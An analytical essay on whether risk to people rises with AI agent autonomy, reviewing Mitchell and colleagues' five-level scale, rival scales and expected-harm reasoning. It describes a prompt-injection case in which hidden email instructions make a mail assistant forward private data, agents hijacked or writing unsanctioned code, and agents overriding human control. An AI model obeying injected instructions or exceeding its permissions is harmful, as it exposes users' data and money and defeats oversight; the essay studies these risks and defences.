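# Does Risk to People Rise with Each Increase in AI Agent Autonomy?

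## AI agents and the five levels of autonomy

An AI agent is software, built on a machine-learned model, that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal a person has set. While a chatbot can answer a question about flights, an agent can search for the flights, compare them, fill in the booking form and pay. Companies began to market agents heavily at the end of 2024. Most agents run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue any text they receive.

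In February 2025, Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes AI models, argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow as users hand more control to an agent. They concluded that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, and that semi-autonomous ones, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

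To judge whether risk to people rises with each increase in an AI agent's autonomy, readers need to know what an agent consists of, what "more autonomous" means, and what it would take for risk to rise.

### From language model to agent

A language model on its own only takes in text and returns text, so it cannot send an email or move money. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened Claude to outside developers in 2023, the service only returned one reply to each request, and the developer's application determined what to do next. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes how developers then built agents on top of this service by writing a loop.

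The loop is an ordinary program. It starts by sending the model a task, a list of tools (a search function, a calendar, a payment system) and instructions on how to request one. The model replies with text that names a tool and its inputs in a format the program can read, such as `get_weather(Paris)`. The program runs that tool, adds the result to a record of everything so far, and sends the whole record back to the model, which names the next tool. The loop ends when the model's output signals that the task is finished. *What are agents?*, a page in Hugging Face's documentation for smolagents, its library for building agents, shows the core of the loop in five lines of code. Developers can also cap the number of steps, which smolagents limits to 20 by default.

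The model never acts on the world directly. It proposes actions and a separate program runs them, so much of the control over an agent sits outside the model. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four parts: the model, the tools, the environment (where the agent runs and which files and systems it can reach) and the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model). Its example is an agent that files receipts after a business trip. If a hotel charge exceeds the nightly cap, the agent might stop and ask whether it may fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. A developer could also make the agent much less autonomous, without changing the model, by adding one instruction to the harness that it must never submit a claim without the user's confirmation.

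### The five levels

Mitchell and colleagues rank systems on a five-level scale they adapted from smolagents. The levels differ in which parts of the program's flow the model's output determines.

| Level | Name | What the model's output determines | What people still determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything the program does |
| 2 | Router | Which prepared branch the program takes | The branches, and what happens on each |
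| 3 | Tool call | Which function to run, and with what values | Which functions exist, and when the program asks for one |
| 4 | Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, in what order, and when to stop | Which functions exist |
| 5 | Fully autonomous agent | All of the above, plus new functions written as code | Nothing, in the paper's version of the scale |

Take a shop that sells kitchenware online. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked, and she wants her money back.

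At level one, the shop's program passes the customer's message to the model and displays the text it returns, perhaps a summary and a draft reply. The model controls only that text. An employee reads it, looks up the order, decides whether the shop owes her anything, and makes the payment.

A level-two system sorts the message. In one example from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, the model labels each message as a general question, a refund request or a call for technical support, and the program then follows the branch a developer wrote for that label. The refund branch is all conventional code. It might open a form with the order details filled in for an employee to approve. If the model gets the label wrong, the customer ends up in the wrong queue.

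At level three, the model chooses which function the program runs and with what values. For example, it might return "issue refund", the order number and £34. The developer wrote the refund function and decided that the program would make one call at this point, but the model supplied the £34, which may be wrong.

At level four, the agent runs in a loop, so the same message can set off a sequence of steps that nobody planned. The agent looks up the order, finds that the kettle was part of a discounted set, reads the returns policy to learn how the shop splits the price, refunds that share, emails the customer and closes the case. This is useful because customers ask for things no developer foresaw. Hugging Face's documentation gives the example of a surfer who has forgotten his passport, may arrive on Wednesday instead of Monday, and asks about surfing on Tuesday with cancellation insurance.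 A fixed set of branches would not cover that request. People still control which tools the agent can use, so it cannot make a bank transfer unless they give it a tool for that.

Now suppose the customer's card has expired and the payment company rejects the refund. A level-four agent has no other tool for sending the money, so it has to report the failure. A level-five agent can write and run a short program that sends the money by bank transfer. Nobody at the shop tested this program or knew it would exist. It may refund the customer as intended, or it may send the money to a stranger.

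Mitchell and colleagues describe the top level in two ways. In their table, a system qualifies if the model creates and executes new code. Their text sets a much stricter test, under which a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming agent on the market since 2025, routinely writes and runs code, so level five products already exist under the looser definition. A programming agent confined to a sealed-off workspace would not meet the stricter one, because it cannot go beyond constraints set in advance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, follows earlier authors in stating that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which makes sense only under something like the stricter definition. The recommendation against development is also much easier to defend under that definition, which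 is the one Mitchell and colleagues use when they make it.

Some of the confusion about the scale comes from its history. The version in the smolagents documentation has six rows, including one for agents that start other agents, and calls the top row "Code Agents". The same page recommends letting a model write its actions as code, because code is more flexible than a fixed list of commands, though it advises against using an agent where a fixed procedure will do. An earlier Hugging Face essay, *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), already calls the top row "fully autonomous" but still has the developer define the system's high-level functions at that level. The paper removes the developer's role and gives control to the system alone. It argues that nobody should build agents at this level, which the documentation had used to describe a programming technique.

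A second complication is that the scale measures how far the model, rather than the developer's code, steers the program, not how closely a person supervises it. The refund branch at level two could be code that automatically pays every claim under £50. The shop would then pay out money without an employee checking, but the system would still be a router. A level-four agent, meanwhile, might have to wait for an employee's approval before each payment. Mitchell and colleagues say that higher levels come with less input from the user as well as less code from the developer. The two usually do decline together, but when they don't, the level number alone is a poor guide to how much control a person has given up. This is one reason why rival scales rank agents by the user's role instead.

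### Autonomy, capability and permissions

Autonomy here means how much an agent decides and does without a person directing or approving it. It is easy to confuse with capability, which is what the agent can do if allowed, and with permissions, which are the data, accounts, tools and networks the agent is allowed to use.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) mainly argues that an agent's autonomy can vary separately from what it is able to do. It treats autonomy as something a developer chooses, not as a by-product of a better model. It compares an agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day with one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. The calculator agent has more autonomy and far narrower permissions, and most people would guess that it is also the safer of the two.

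ExxonMobil decides how much autonomy to give an AI system separately from how capable the system is, as Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They compare this to an employee who can do a job alone but still needs a signature first. They rate two systems in use at the firm on two five-step scales, one for capability and one for the autonomy the company allows. The first system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could run whole repair jobs unsupervised, but a person approves the consequential steps because a bad repair can corrupt other data downstream. The second helps engineers review some 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks, but the company lets it only advise because nobody can take back a wrongly sized piece of equipment once it is down a well. Zheng and colleagues leave the evaluation of their framework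 to later work, so the two cases are evidence that a firm can hold autonomy below capability, but not of how much harm this prevents.

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, gives the clearest example of how the properties combine to produce a single harm. An assistant has access to someone's mailbox in order to summarise incoming mail. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them, searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding what it finds. OWASP offers three remedies, any one of which would stop the theft: the developer could give the assistant a mail tool that cannot send, log it in to the mail server with read-only rights, or require the user to press "send" on every message. Only the third reduces the assistant's autonomy, since the first two just narrow its permissions.

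Comparing levels is difficult because agents at different levels may also differ in capability and permissions. If a level-four refund agent does more damage than a level-two router, the cause may be its greater autonomy or its access to the payment system, which the router lacks. A fair test would hold capability and permissions fixed and change only the autonomy. The five-level scale does not quite allow this at the top level, because an agent that writes its own tools has no fixed limit on the tools it can use.

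### What it means for risk to rise

Mitchell and colleagues give no formula for risk. They go through fourteen values, such as privacy and safety, and describe in words what could go wrong with each as autonomy increases. To ask whether the total goes up, one needs a way of adding, and the usual one is expected harm: take each bad outcome, multiply its probability by its severity, and sum the results. For an agent at autonomy level $a$,

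$$R(a) = \sum_i p_i(a)\, s_i(a)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $s_i$ is how bad it would be.

Some invented figures for the kitchenware shop illustrate this. Suppose a refund can go wrong in two ways. The system pays the wrong amount in 2 cases out of 100, at an average cost of £40, which adds 80p of expected harm per request. In 1 case out of 10,000 it sends a customer's personal details to a stranger, at a cost of £5,000, which adds 50p. The total is £1.30. The shop then moves to a more autonomous system. Wrong amounts fall to 1 in 100 because the agent checks the order itself, but leaks rise to 4 in 10,000 because it handles more data with less human oversight. Expected harm is now 40p from wrong amounts and £2 from leaks, so the total rises to £2.40 even though the risk of paying the wrong amount has halved.

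The formula has drawbacks. It needs a common unit for harms as different as a wrong payment for a kettle, a ruined reputation and, at the extreme, a death, the kind of harm that worries Mitchell and colleagues most. It also departs a little from their wording. "More risks arise" could mean that the list of possible harms gets longer, and a very unlikely new harm lengthens the list but barely changes the sum. The sum is a better guide than the length of the list for someone deciding whether to use an agent.

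A quantity is monotonic in autonomy, as the word is used here, if it never falls as autonomy rises. It may stay flat from one level to the next, but a single drop is enough to break the pattern. Here are two made-up shops, with expected harm per refund at each level:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A | £1 | £2 | £4 | £7 | £15 |
| Shop B | £3 | £2 | £4 | £7 | £15 |

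Risk rises with each level of autonomy in Shop A but dips at level two in Shop B, so more autonomy does not always mean more risk in Shop B. The dip may occur because tired employees at level one mistype amounts when copying them from one screen to another, while the level-two system takes the amount straight from the order.

But level five is just as dangerous in Shop B as in Shop A. So even if risk doesn't rise at every level, it could still be right that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. Risk might also rise at every step and a higher level still be worth having, if the benefits grow faster than the expected harm. Mitchell and colleagues deny that this happens at the top, where they find "no clear benefit", but allow that it may happen lower down. Their case therefore depends on two separate questions, whether risk rises at every step and whether the benefits keep pace.

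## The argument, value by value

To reach their claim, Mitchell and colleagues collected what others had written about what agents are, what they can do, and what good or harm they might bring. The sources included academic papers from the 1990s, product pages, surveys of how professionals use or imagine using agents, case studies of systems already at work, and news articles. They picked out the recurring selling points and settled on fourteen values, each with a benefit, a risk or both in the material. Then they judged how rising autonomy levels affect each value.

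They did not run agents, count incidents or otherwise measure harm, and they do not report whether other people given the same material would have reached the same judgements. They offer the list as "a starting point for ethical deliberation". A survey like this is a good way to find out what might go wrong, because it can include harms that haven't happened yet, but it is poorly suited to finding out how much more likely or serious a harm becomes from one level to the next.

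The list also reflects its source material. Much of that was marketing, so the list mixes product features, such as flexibility and relevance, with things people can lose, such as privacy. It omits accountability, although Feng and colleagues note scholars' concern that accountability for an AI system's actions is becoming harder to trace. They also mention slow harms, such as the loss of people's skills and critical thinking, but these have no separate entry among the fourteen. The list may therefore understate the rise in risk as easily as overstate it.

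Concern about this risk predates the current products. In 2023, Chan, Salganik and colleagues presented *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Mitchell and colleagues cite it on the urgent need to anticipate the risks of growing agency, and they add a breakdown of those risks by value.

### Fourteen values and three patterns

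Mitchell and colleagues sort the effects of autonomy into three patterns. An inherent risk comes from the underlying model and is present at every level of autonomy. For example, a language model can invent facts whether it only drafts an email or also sends it. An amplified risk gets worse as autonomy increases. With a countervailing value, more autonomy creates both risks and opportunities. A value can show more than one pattern. Accuracy, for instance, has an inherent risk that autonomy amplifies.

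The table below compares the ratings in the body of the paper with those in its appendix, which goes through all fourteen values again level by level. "Rising" means an amplified risk, and "mixed" means a countervailing value.

| Value | What could go wrong | Inherent risk? | Body | Appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Errors cascade from one step to the next | Yes | Rising | Rising |
| Consistency | Similar cases get different treatment | Yes | Rising | Rising |
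| Flexibility | The agent can damage more connected systems | No | Rising | Rising |
| Humanlikeness | Users become dependent on the system | Yes | Rising | Mixed |
| Privacy | Personal data gets out | No | Rising | Rising |
| Safety | Harmless steps combine into a harmful one | No | Rising | Rising |
| Security | Attackers take control of the agent | No | Rising | Rising |
| Trust | People rely on an unreliable system | Yes | Rising | Rising |
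| Truthfulness | False information spreads further | Yes | Rising | Rising |
| Assistiveness | Agents replace workers | No | Mixed | Mixed |
| Efficiency | Finding and fixing errors eats up the time saved | No | Mixed | Mixed |
| Equity | Bias in the training data carries over | Yes | Mixed | Rising |
| Relevance | Users see only what confirms their views | No | Mixed | Mixed |
| Sustainability | Models use energy and water | Yes | Mixed | Mixed |

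The body and the appendix each have nine values for which risk rises with autonomy, but one includes equity where the other includes humanlikeness. The body gives little support for including humanlikeness. Mitchell and colleagues warn there that people may become addicted to a humanlike system or emotionally entangled with it. But they then say that uncanny humanlikeness is possible even in the simplest systems, so every level carries the benefits and the risks, which means the risk does not rise with autonomy. They also leave humanlikeness out of their summary of the risks that increase.

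Equity is harder to classify. Most of the risk comes from biased training data and is the same at any level, but the chance that an agent replaces a worker grows with autonomy. An agent might also improve equity by showing how long each person has spoken in a meeting, which could help people whose colleagues talk over them. The appendix describes a much worse outcome at the top level, where a system creates and amplifies biases that nobody can detect or correct, and Mitchell and colleagues don't explain the difference.

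A bigger discrepancy is that "countervailing" has two meanings. In the body, it means that autonomy creates both risks and opportunities, so risk can rise at every step as long as benefits rise too. For example, an agent that takes on more of a company's work might help the staff more but also lead to more of them losing their jobs. In the key to the appendix table, the symbol for "countervailing" means that risk may or may not increase with autonomy. From the body's definition, readers could conclude that risk rises for all fourteen values, but from the appendix's, only for nine.

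Counting values also overstates the evidence, because the values overlap. If a model invents a discount and a customer acts on it, that is a failure of both accuracy and truthfulness. A hijacked agent that forwards private email damages privacy, security and safety at once. The entry for trust rests entirely on every other rising value in the body except humanlikeness: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, privacy, safety, security and truthfulness. The nine ratings reflect perhaps four separate reasons to expect more harm: errors build up, private data gets out, outsiders take control, and the agent exceeds the limits people set.

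### The appendix, level by level

Showing that risk rises with each increase in autonomy requires comparing neighbouring levels, and only the appendix does this for every value. Its row for accuracy is the clearest. At level one, people can easily spot and fix factual errors. At level two, a router may take the wrong branch, but the system leaves a clear record and someone can reverse the action. At level three, a failed tool call produces an error message, though fixing the fault may take technical skill. At level four, chains of errors lead to misleading conclusions that are increasingly hard to identify. At level five, an agent invents entirely fictional scenarios and acts on them, and nobody can verify or correct what it does.

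Errors become harder for people to catch along this row, but nothing in it suggests that the model makes more errors per step. The difficulty of catching errors is still a coherent reason to expect more harm, since an error caught in time usually does little damage. This reasoning assumes, however, that people at level one actually check the model's work. A manager who pastes a model's summary into a report without reading it gains nothing from being able to correct it.

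Several rows compare a tightly restricted system at the bottom with an unrestricted one at the top. The privacy row starts with "strictly limited data access" and ends with access to all available sources. These are differences in permissions, which a developer can set separately from autonomy at most levels. A level-one chatbot can receive a patient's whole medical record if a doctor pastes it in, and a level-four agent can have access to a single calendar. The same problem affects an example in the body, where Mitchell and colleagues warn under flexibility that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. A level-three system with one payment function could do that too, if the model supplied a large enough amount.

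For consistency, the appendix seems to set the risk at level one too low, describing systems there as giving "completely predictable outputs". In the body of the paper, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that found language models highly inconsistent, and they treat this as an inherent risk at every level. If the body is right, the risk increases less from level one upwards than the appendix suggests.

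In the flexibility row, the risk arguably even falls from level two to level three. At level two, the risk is having several "security surfaces" to protect, meaning places where an attacker might get in. At level three, it is version conflicts and compatibility problems, which most people would prefer to a break-in. Mitchell and colleagues probably didn't intend a dip here, and some other entries under "risk" aren't dangers to people. The risk to efficiency at level one, for example, is that the system can do only basic operations. But the entries are too short to show whether risk rises at every step.

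The colours in the table show whether benefits outweigh risks, roughly match them or fall short of them. Mitchell and colleagues warn in the caption that the colours do not show absolute levels of risk. A value's colour could go from best to worst with no change in risk if the benefits shrank.

### From the values to the recommendation

Mitchell and colleagues don't present their argument in numbered steps. A reconstruction might go like this:

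1. At each higher level, the model determines more of what the system does and people determine less. (Definitional)
2. The models behind current agents make mistakes, behave inconsistently and are open to manipulation. (Empirical)
3. The less people determine, the fewer of these failures they prevent or catch, and the more harm the failures do. (Empirical)
4. So risk to people rises with each level. (Conclusion from 1 to 3)
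5. A fully autonomous agent can write and run code beyond limits that people set in advance. (Definitional)
6. Such an agent could override human control and cause some of the worst harms, including deaths. (Empirical)
7. Full autonomy has no clear benefit. (Partly empirical, partly evaluative)
8. Nobody should develop a system with grave foreseeable harms and no clear benefit when a safer alternative is available. (Evaluative)
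9. So nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. (Conclusion from 5 to 8)

Premise 1 follows from the way the scale is built, and few people who have used a language model would dispute premise 2. The weak points are premise 3 and the step from it to the conclusion that risk always rises. Giving up control increases risk only if whatever takes over does worse, even though "ceding control" sounds dangerous. A tired driver, for example, becomes safer by handing the wheel to a rested friend.

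Premise 3 covers the model's failures and how many of them people catch, but not the errors people make themselves. When an agent takes over a step, its errors replace those a person would have made, which may have been worse. So risk could fall at some level of autonomy even if premise 3 is true, as it does in the invented Shop B, where tired employees mistype amounts. To rule this out, Mitchell and colleagues would need to compare the two error rates, which their method does not do.

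Such a dip would not undermine the recommendation, because premises 5 to 8 don't depend on premise 3. The recommendation depends much more on premise 6. In February 2025, Mitchell and colleagues argued for that premise by describing what an agent could do with complete freedom to write and run code, but they cited no case of an agent that had overridden its operators. Their argument shows that the harm is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. If the harm is bad enough, even a low probability may justify the recommendation, and how low is partly a matter of values.

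A short philosophical passage supports premise 7. Autonomy may be worth having for its own sake in a person, but Mitchell and colleagues see no comparable reason to give it to software, because philosophers commonly explain agency in terms of beliefs, desires and acting for reasons, and AI systems are not known to have such mental states. If they're right, the case for full autonomy has to rest on what it does for people. Someone who thinks AI systems might have minds could dispute this, but having minds wouldn't by itself make the systems safer.

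Mitchell and colleagues also consider people who want full autonomy. Some think it would help scientists understand human intelligence or would compensate for human error and irrationality. Others want artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can match people across most kinds of mental work, and hope it could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. One philosopher they cite has argued that AGI has to be fully autonomous. If so, opposing full autonomy means opposing AGI.

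They answer that if anyone builds AGI, people should always keep some control over it. This states their position more than it addresses the objection. They don't say how much of the benefit would survive under human control, which supporters of full autonomy will want to know. The paper also presents the opposing side rather weakly. It cites a 2015 newspaper interview with Alex Garland, director of the science-fiction film *Ex Machina*, for the idea that AI might compensate for human irrationality.

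### How misplaced trust spreads harm

Mitchell and colleagues give trust a different role from the other thirteen values. They found nothing in recent writing about how agents benefit or harm trust itself, only advice that systems should deserve it. They worry about misplaced trust in an unsafe system, which they say can turn one harm into many in a "snowball effect".

Their example is hijacking, in which an outsider gets an agent to follow instructions its user never gave. Suppose a user trusts her assistant enough to connect it to her email, contacts and bank statements, and to stop checking what it does. An attacker gets the assistant to send out confidential information, which is a breach of security and privacy. The attacker then uses the information to take her money or ruin her reputation, and goes through her contacts to find the next people to attack. Because she trusted the assistant,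 it had access to more of her data, and nobody was watching when it sent the data out.

Trust can also make a more reliable system more dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues point out that if a system is right most of the time, people are more likely to trust it inappropriately when it is wrong. Suppose an agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 tasks, and wary staff catch all but 5 before they do damage. A better model makes only 10 errors in the same number of tasks, but the staff relax and miss 6 of them, so the number of damaging errors rises from 5 to 6.

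The effect depends on the numbers. If the staff had missed only 4 of the 10 errors, the better model would have come out ahead. The effect can also occur at any level, since people can trust even a level-one chatbot far too much, but the level changes how much harm that trust can do. An employee at the kitchenware shop who approves a drafted reply without reading it sends out one bad email. If she leaves a level-four agent alone for a weekend, it may pay out hundreds of bad refunds.

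This also makes it hard to add up the risks one value at a time. When people stop paying attention, a privacy breach, a fraudulent payment and an unnoticed error may all become more likely. Likewise, one safeguard may reduce several risks. Requiring the user to approve every outgoing message, one of OWASP's remedies for such an attack, might also have prevented the theft and the attacks on her contacts.

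### The nuclear false alarm

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the highest stakes with a false alarm from 1980. By their account, American computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations and command posts prepared for war. People compared the readings of different warning systems, found that they disagreed, and recognised the alarm as false. Mitchell and colleagues call this a sobering lesson about ceding human control to autonomous systems.

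The warning computers reported an attack but could not launch anything, and people decided how to respond. On the five-level scale, the computers would rank near the bottom, with systems whose output someone reads before acting on it. So the case shows limited autonomy working as it should, despite the error. The warning about greater autonomy comes from imagining the same error in a system that could fire missiles by itself, and it's hard to disagree that this would have been far worse.

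But this imagined system has no check. A fairer comparison would be with an automated system that also had to check several independent sensors against each other before acting. Suppose officers would mistake 1 false alarm in 1,000 for a real attack, and the automated check would mistake 1 in 2,000. The automated check would be safer on false alarms, yet the events of 1980 could still have happened exactly as they did. One success isn't enough to tell whether a safeguard is very good or is mediocre and happened to work that day.

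The record of nuclear false alarms also suffers from selection bias. We know these alarms as close calls because war did not follow. If human judgement had failed in one of them, few people might have survived to record it. A list of near-misses in which people prevented disaster will therefore look encouraging however reliable people really are.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* adds three crises in which human judgement helped: the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a false alarm in September 1983, and Able Archer, a military exercise later that year. In each, a person's judgement was more sensible than the doctrine of the time. These cases support human control better than the 1980 case does, because the people involved did more than compare instruments. A machine trained to follow the doctrine might well have done so. Brookings also warns against assuming that people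 will always show restraint. Four fortunate outcomes, including the one in 1980, are too few to estimate how often they will.

The false alarm supports giving a person a veto where one irreversible error could kill millions of people, which is a narrower conclusion than the one about autonomy in general. No one can test a launch system on hundreds of real nuclear crises to learn its error rate, so it would be reckless to wait for proof that it is worse than people before requiring that veto. Most uses of agents don't carry this risk. If an agent wrongly refunds a kettle, the shop loses £34, and it can afford to find out by trial whether the agent makes more mistakes than its employees.

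### A parallel case and later statements

Adewumi and colleagues reached a similar position in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, published in July 2025, five months after Mitchell's paper. They distinguish three levels of autonomy and offer twelve arguments for their conclusion, then reply to six counterarguments. They draw on a wider literature, including work on autonomous weapons, legal liability and superintelligent computers. One article they cite makes a moral case in favour of autonomous weapons.

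Two groups using different scales agree about full autonomy, which suggests that the concern doesn't depend on exactly how the levels are drawn. But the two papers agree only about the top of the scale. Twelve arguments against full autonomy could all be sound and still not show whether a router is riskier than a simple processor, or a multi-step agent riskier than a single tool call.

In the February 2025 abstract, Mitchell and colleagues state that people face more risks as users hand over more control. On 20 October 2025 they revised the paper and rewrote the abstract to put more emphasis on full autonomy. This makes the paper's main message easier to defend, because its recommendation can hold even if risk doesn't rise at every level. The quotations and ratings discussed above all come from the February version. The same four people also made the argument for general readers in a March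 2025 essay for *MIT Technology Review*.

In an interview for the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, Mitchell said that innovation was most needed in guardrails, security and the handling of privacy breaches, because agents were reaching the market without corresponding advances in those areas. If better guardrails can reduce the harm an agent does at a given level of autonomy, then how fast risk rises with autonomy, and whether it rises at all between two levels, would depend partly on what developers build around the model.

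## When more autonomy has to mean more risk

Risk rises with each increase in autonomy only if two conditions hold. First, there must be a way to tell which of two agents has more autonomy, or "each increase" has no clear meaning. Second, expected harm must go up whenever autonomy does. Neither condition is guaranteed, because researchers rank autonomy in conflicting ways and expected harm depends on several factors that autonomy can push in different directions.

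### Rival scales of autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much of the program's flow the model determines, while Feng and colleagues rank them by the role left to the user. Both scales have five levels, but the levels don't match.

| Level | Program-flow scale (Mitchell and colleagues) | User-role scale (Feng and colleagues) | What the user does on the user-role scale |
|---|---|---|---|
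| 1 | Simple processor | Operator | Plans and decides, while the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Router | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Tool call | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction, but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Multi-step agent | Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions |
| 5 | Fully autonomous agent | Observer | Reads activity logs and can press an emergency off-switch |

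To show that autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues describe one agent at every level of their scale. The model, the computer, the tools (including a web browser and a way to run code) and the user's request stay the same. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT appeared. At level one, she does the research herself and the agent suggests search terms. At level four, the agent chooses and analyses datasets, and stops only for things like a missing password. At level five, it delivers a finished report, and she can't redirect it while it works.

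This agent can write and run code, so it could count as fully autonomous on the program-flow scale, at least under the looser definition, but the user-role scale would still class it as an agent that needs its user's approval. The kitchenware shop's router that pays small claims automatically is only at level two for program flow but at level five for user role. A multi-step agent that waits for approval before each payment is at level four on both scales, so it has more autonomy than the router on program flow and less on user role.

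Some pairs of agents can't be ranked on either scale. For example, two multi-step refund agents might have the same tools but need human input at different points. Agent A investigates each complaint alone and decides what the shop owes, but an employee must approve the payment. Agent B asks an employee which records to check and how to word the reply, but it decides the amount and pays it without asking. The program-flow scale puts both at level four. The user-role scale puts Agent A at level four but has no place for Agent B, which consults people like a level-three agent but makes payments that even a level-four agent would need approval for. Agent B makes fewer decisions alone, but the one it makes determines how much the shop pays. Most people would guess that Agent B is riskier, but it's much harder to say whether it is more autonomous.

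One response is to stop looking for a single scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score agents on four dimensions, each running from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control, on a scale they adapt from the one for self-driving cars. Efficacy is how far the agent can change its environment, and how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity covers how many subgoals an agent can juggle, and generality covers how many kinds of task it can do. They apply the scheme to four systems:

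| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Each system has four scores, so one system is clearly higher than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Three of the six possible pairs meet this condition: Claude is above ChatGPT-3.5, and both Claude and Waymo are above AlphaGo. In the other three pairs, each system scores higher than the other on at least one dimension.

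AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5, but it can only affect a game of Go, so it scores lower on efficacy, the dimension that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel tie most directly to the level of risk. The two systems differ in almost everything else too, so comparing them isn't a fair test of whether autonomy raises risk. But a regulator who compared products by autonomy alone would worry more about AlphaGo than about ChatGPT-3.5.

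Their own scheme can't rank the two refund agents either. Autonomy level three describes a system that does most tasks independently but relies on a person for "critical determinations". That fits Agent A, but Agent B makes the critical determination itself and relies on a person for everything else.

### Older objections to a single scale

Researchers who study how people work with machines made similar complaints long before language-model agents existed. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argue that the term "autonomy" conflates self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, with self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. They could do a lot on their own, but NASA had a large team of engineers micromanage them because failure would have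 been so costly.

Bradshaw and colleagues also object that levels of autonomy don't always have a consistent order, since the same machine in the same situation can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness. They draw on a 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, which recommended that the Department of Defense stop debating how to define the levels. One of the board's reasons, which applies well to the refund agents, is that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and the work in each can be divided differently between person and computer. A single level number for the whole mission doesn't show those divisions.

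There is a good reply to this, though Mitchell and colleagues don't make it. Their claim needs only an order among versions of the same agent, not a ranking of all agents. Suppose an agent needs a person's approval for its plan, its emails and its payments. If these requirements are removed one at a time, in that order, and nothing else changes, the agent does more without approval at each step and the user cedes more control. "Each increase" then has a clear meaning. Agents A and B still can't be ranked, because each needs an approval that the other doesn't, but the claim no longer has to cover them.

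This reply limits the claim to the effect of removing supervision. The claim no longer covers the paper's five levels, because all the versions are at level four on the program-flow scale. But whether to remove supervision is the choice developers most often face, and the distinction Bradshaw and colleagues draw between self-directedness and self-sufficiency helps make the claim plausible. They describe a machine with high self-directedness and low self-sufficiency as "over-trusted", because people let it operate too freely in a situation beyond its abilities. If a developer keeps removing approvals from an agent that isn't getting any better, the agent will eventually reach that state.

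### Automation and human control

The reply assumes that when a machine does more, people control less. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects that assumption. He traces it to a ten-level scale that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, running from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Sheridan himself later expressed surprise at how seriously people took the levels. Shneiderman replaces the single line with two axes:

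| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Bicycle, piano | Camera, lift |
| Low human control | Clock, mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

A modern camera sets the focus and exposure by itself, but the photographer still decides what to photograph and when. Surgical robots let surgeons make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs, so automation increases the surgeon's control. Shneiderman argues that designers should usually aim for this combination of high automation and high control.

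He sees danger in both too much automation and too much human control. His main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated flight-control system relied on a single sensor and contributed to two fatal crashes. Its designers believed the system couldn't fail, so they left it out of the user manual and didn't train pilots to override it. Excessive human control also kills people, which is why some cars won't start until the driver passes a breath test and some trains automatically limit their speed on curves. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the framework and treats "over-automation" and "over-control" as separate failures, each with its own risks.

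The camera and the surgical robot don't count against Mitchell and colleagues, because their claim is about control that users give up, and the photographer and the surgeon haven't given up much. The land mine even supports their claim. It has hardly any automation, yet it is deadly because nobody controls what sets it off. Others who use Shneiderman's axes also worry most about high autonomy with little human control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader can react.

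The airbag and the pacemaker are real counterexamples, since both would be less safe if they had to wait for a person's approval. But Shneiderman notes that such devices need extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. He favors high automation with low human control for predictable, well-understood tasks, but wants human control to stay high for complex tasks in changing conditions. Companies sell AI agents mostly for such complex tasks, so his framework supports Mitchell and colleagues' claim for much of the current market, even though it contradicts the claim as a general rule.

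### Expected harm as a product

Suppose, then, that a developer removes approvals from one agent, step by step, and leaves its model, tools and permissions alone. Does expected harm have to rise? For a single kind of error, it is the product of four factors:

$$H = N \times e \times m \times L$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions the agent takes, $e$ is the share of actions that are wrong, $m$ is the share of errors that nobody catches in time, and $L$ is the average loss from an uncaught error. If the agent goes from autonomy level 1 to level 2 on any scale, expected harm changes by the ratio

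$$\frac{H_2}{H_1} = \frac{N_2}{N_1} \times \frac{e_2}{e_1} \times \frac{m_2}{m_1} \times \frac{L_2}{L_1}$$

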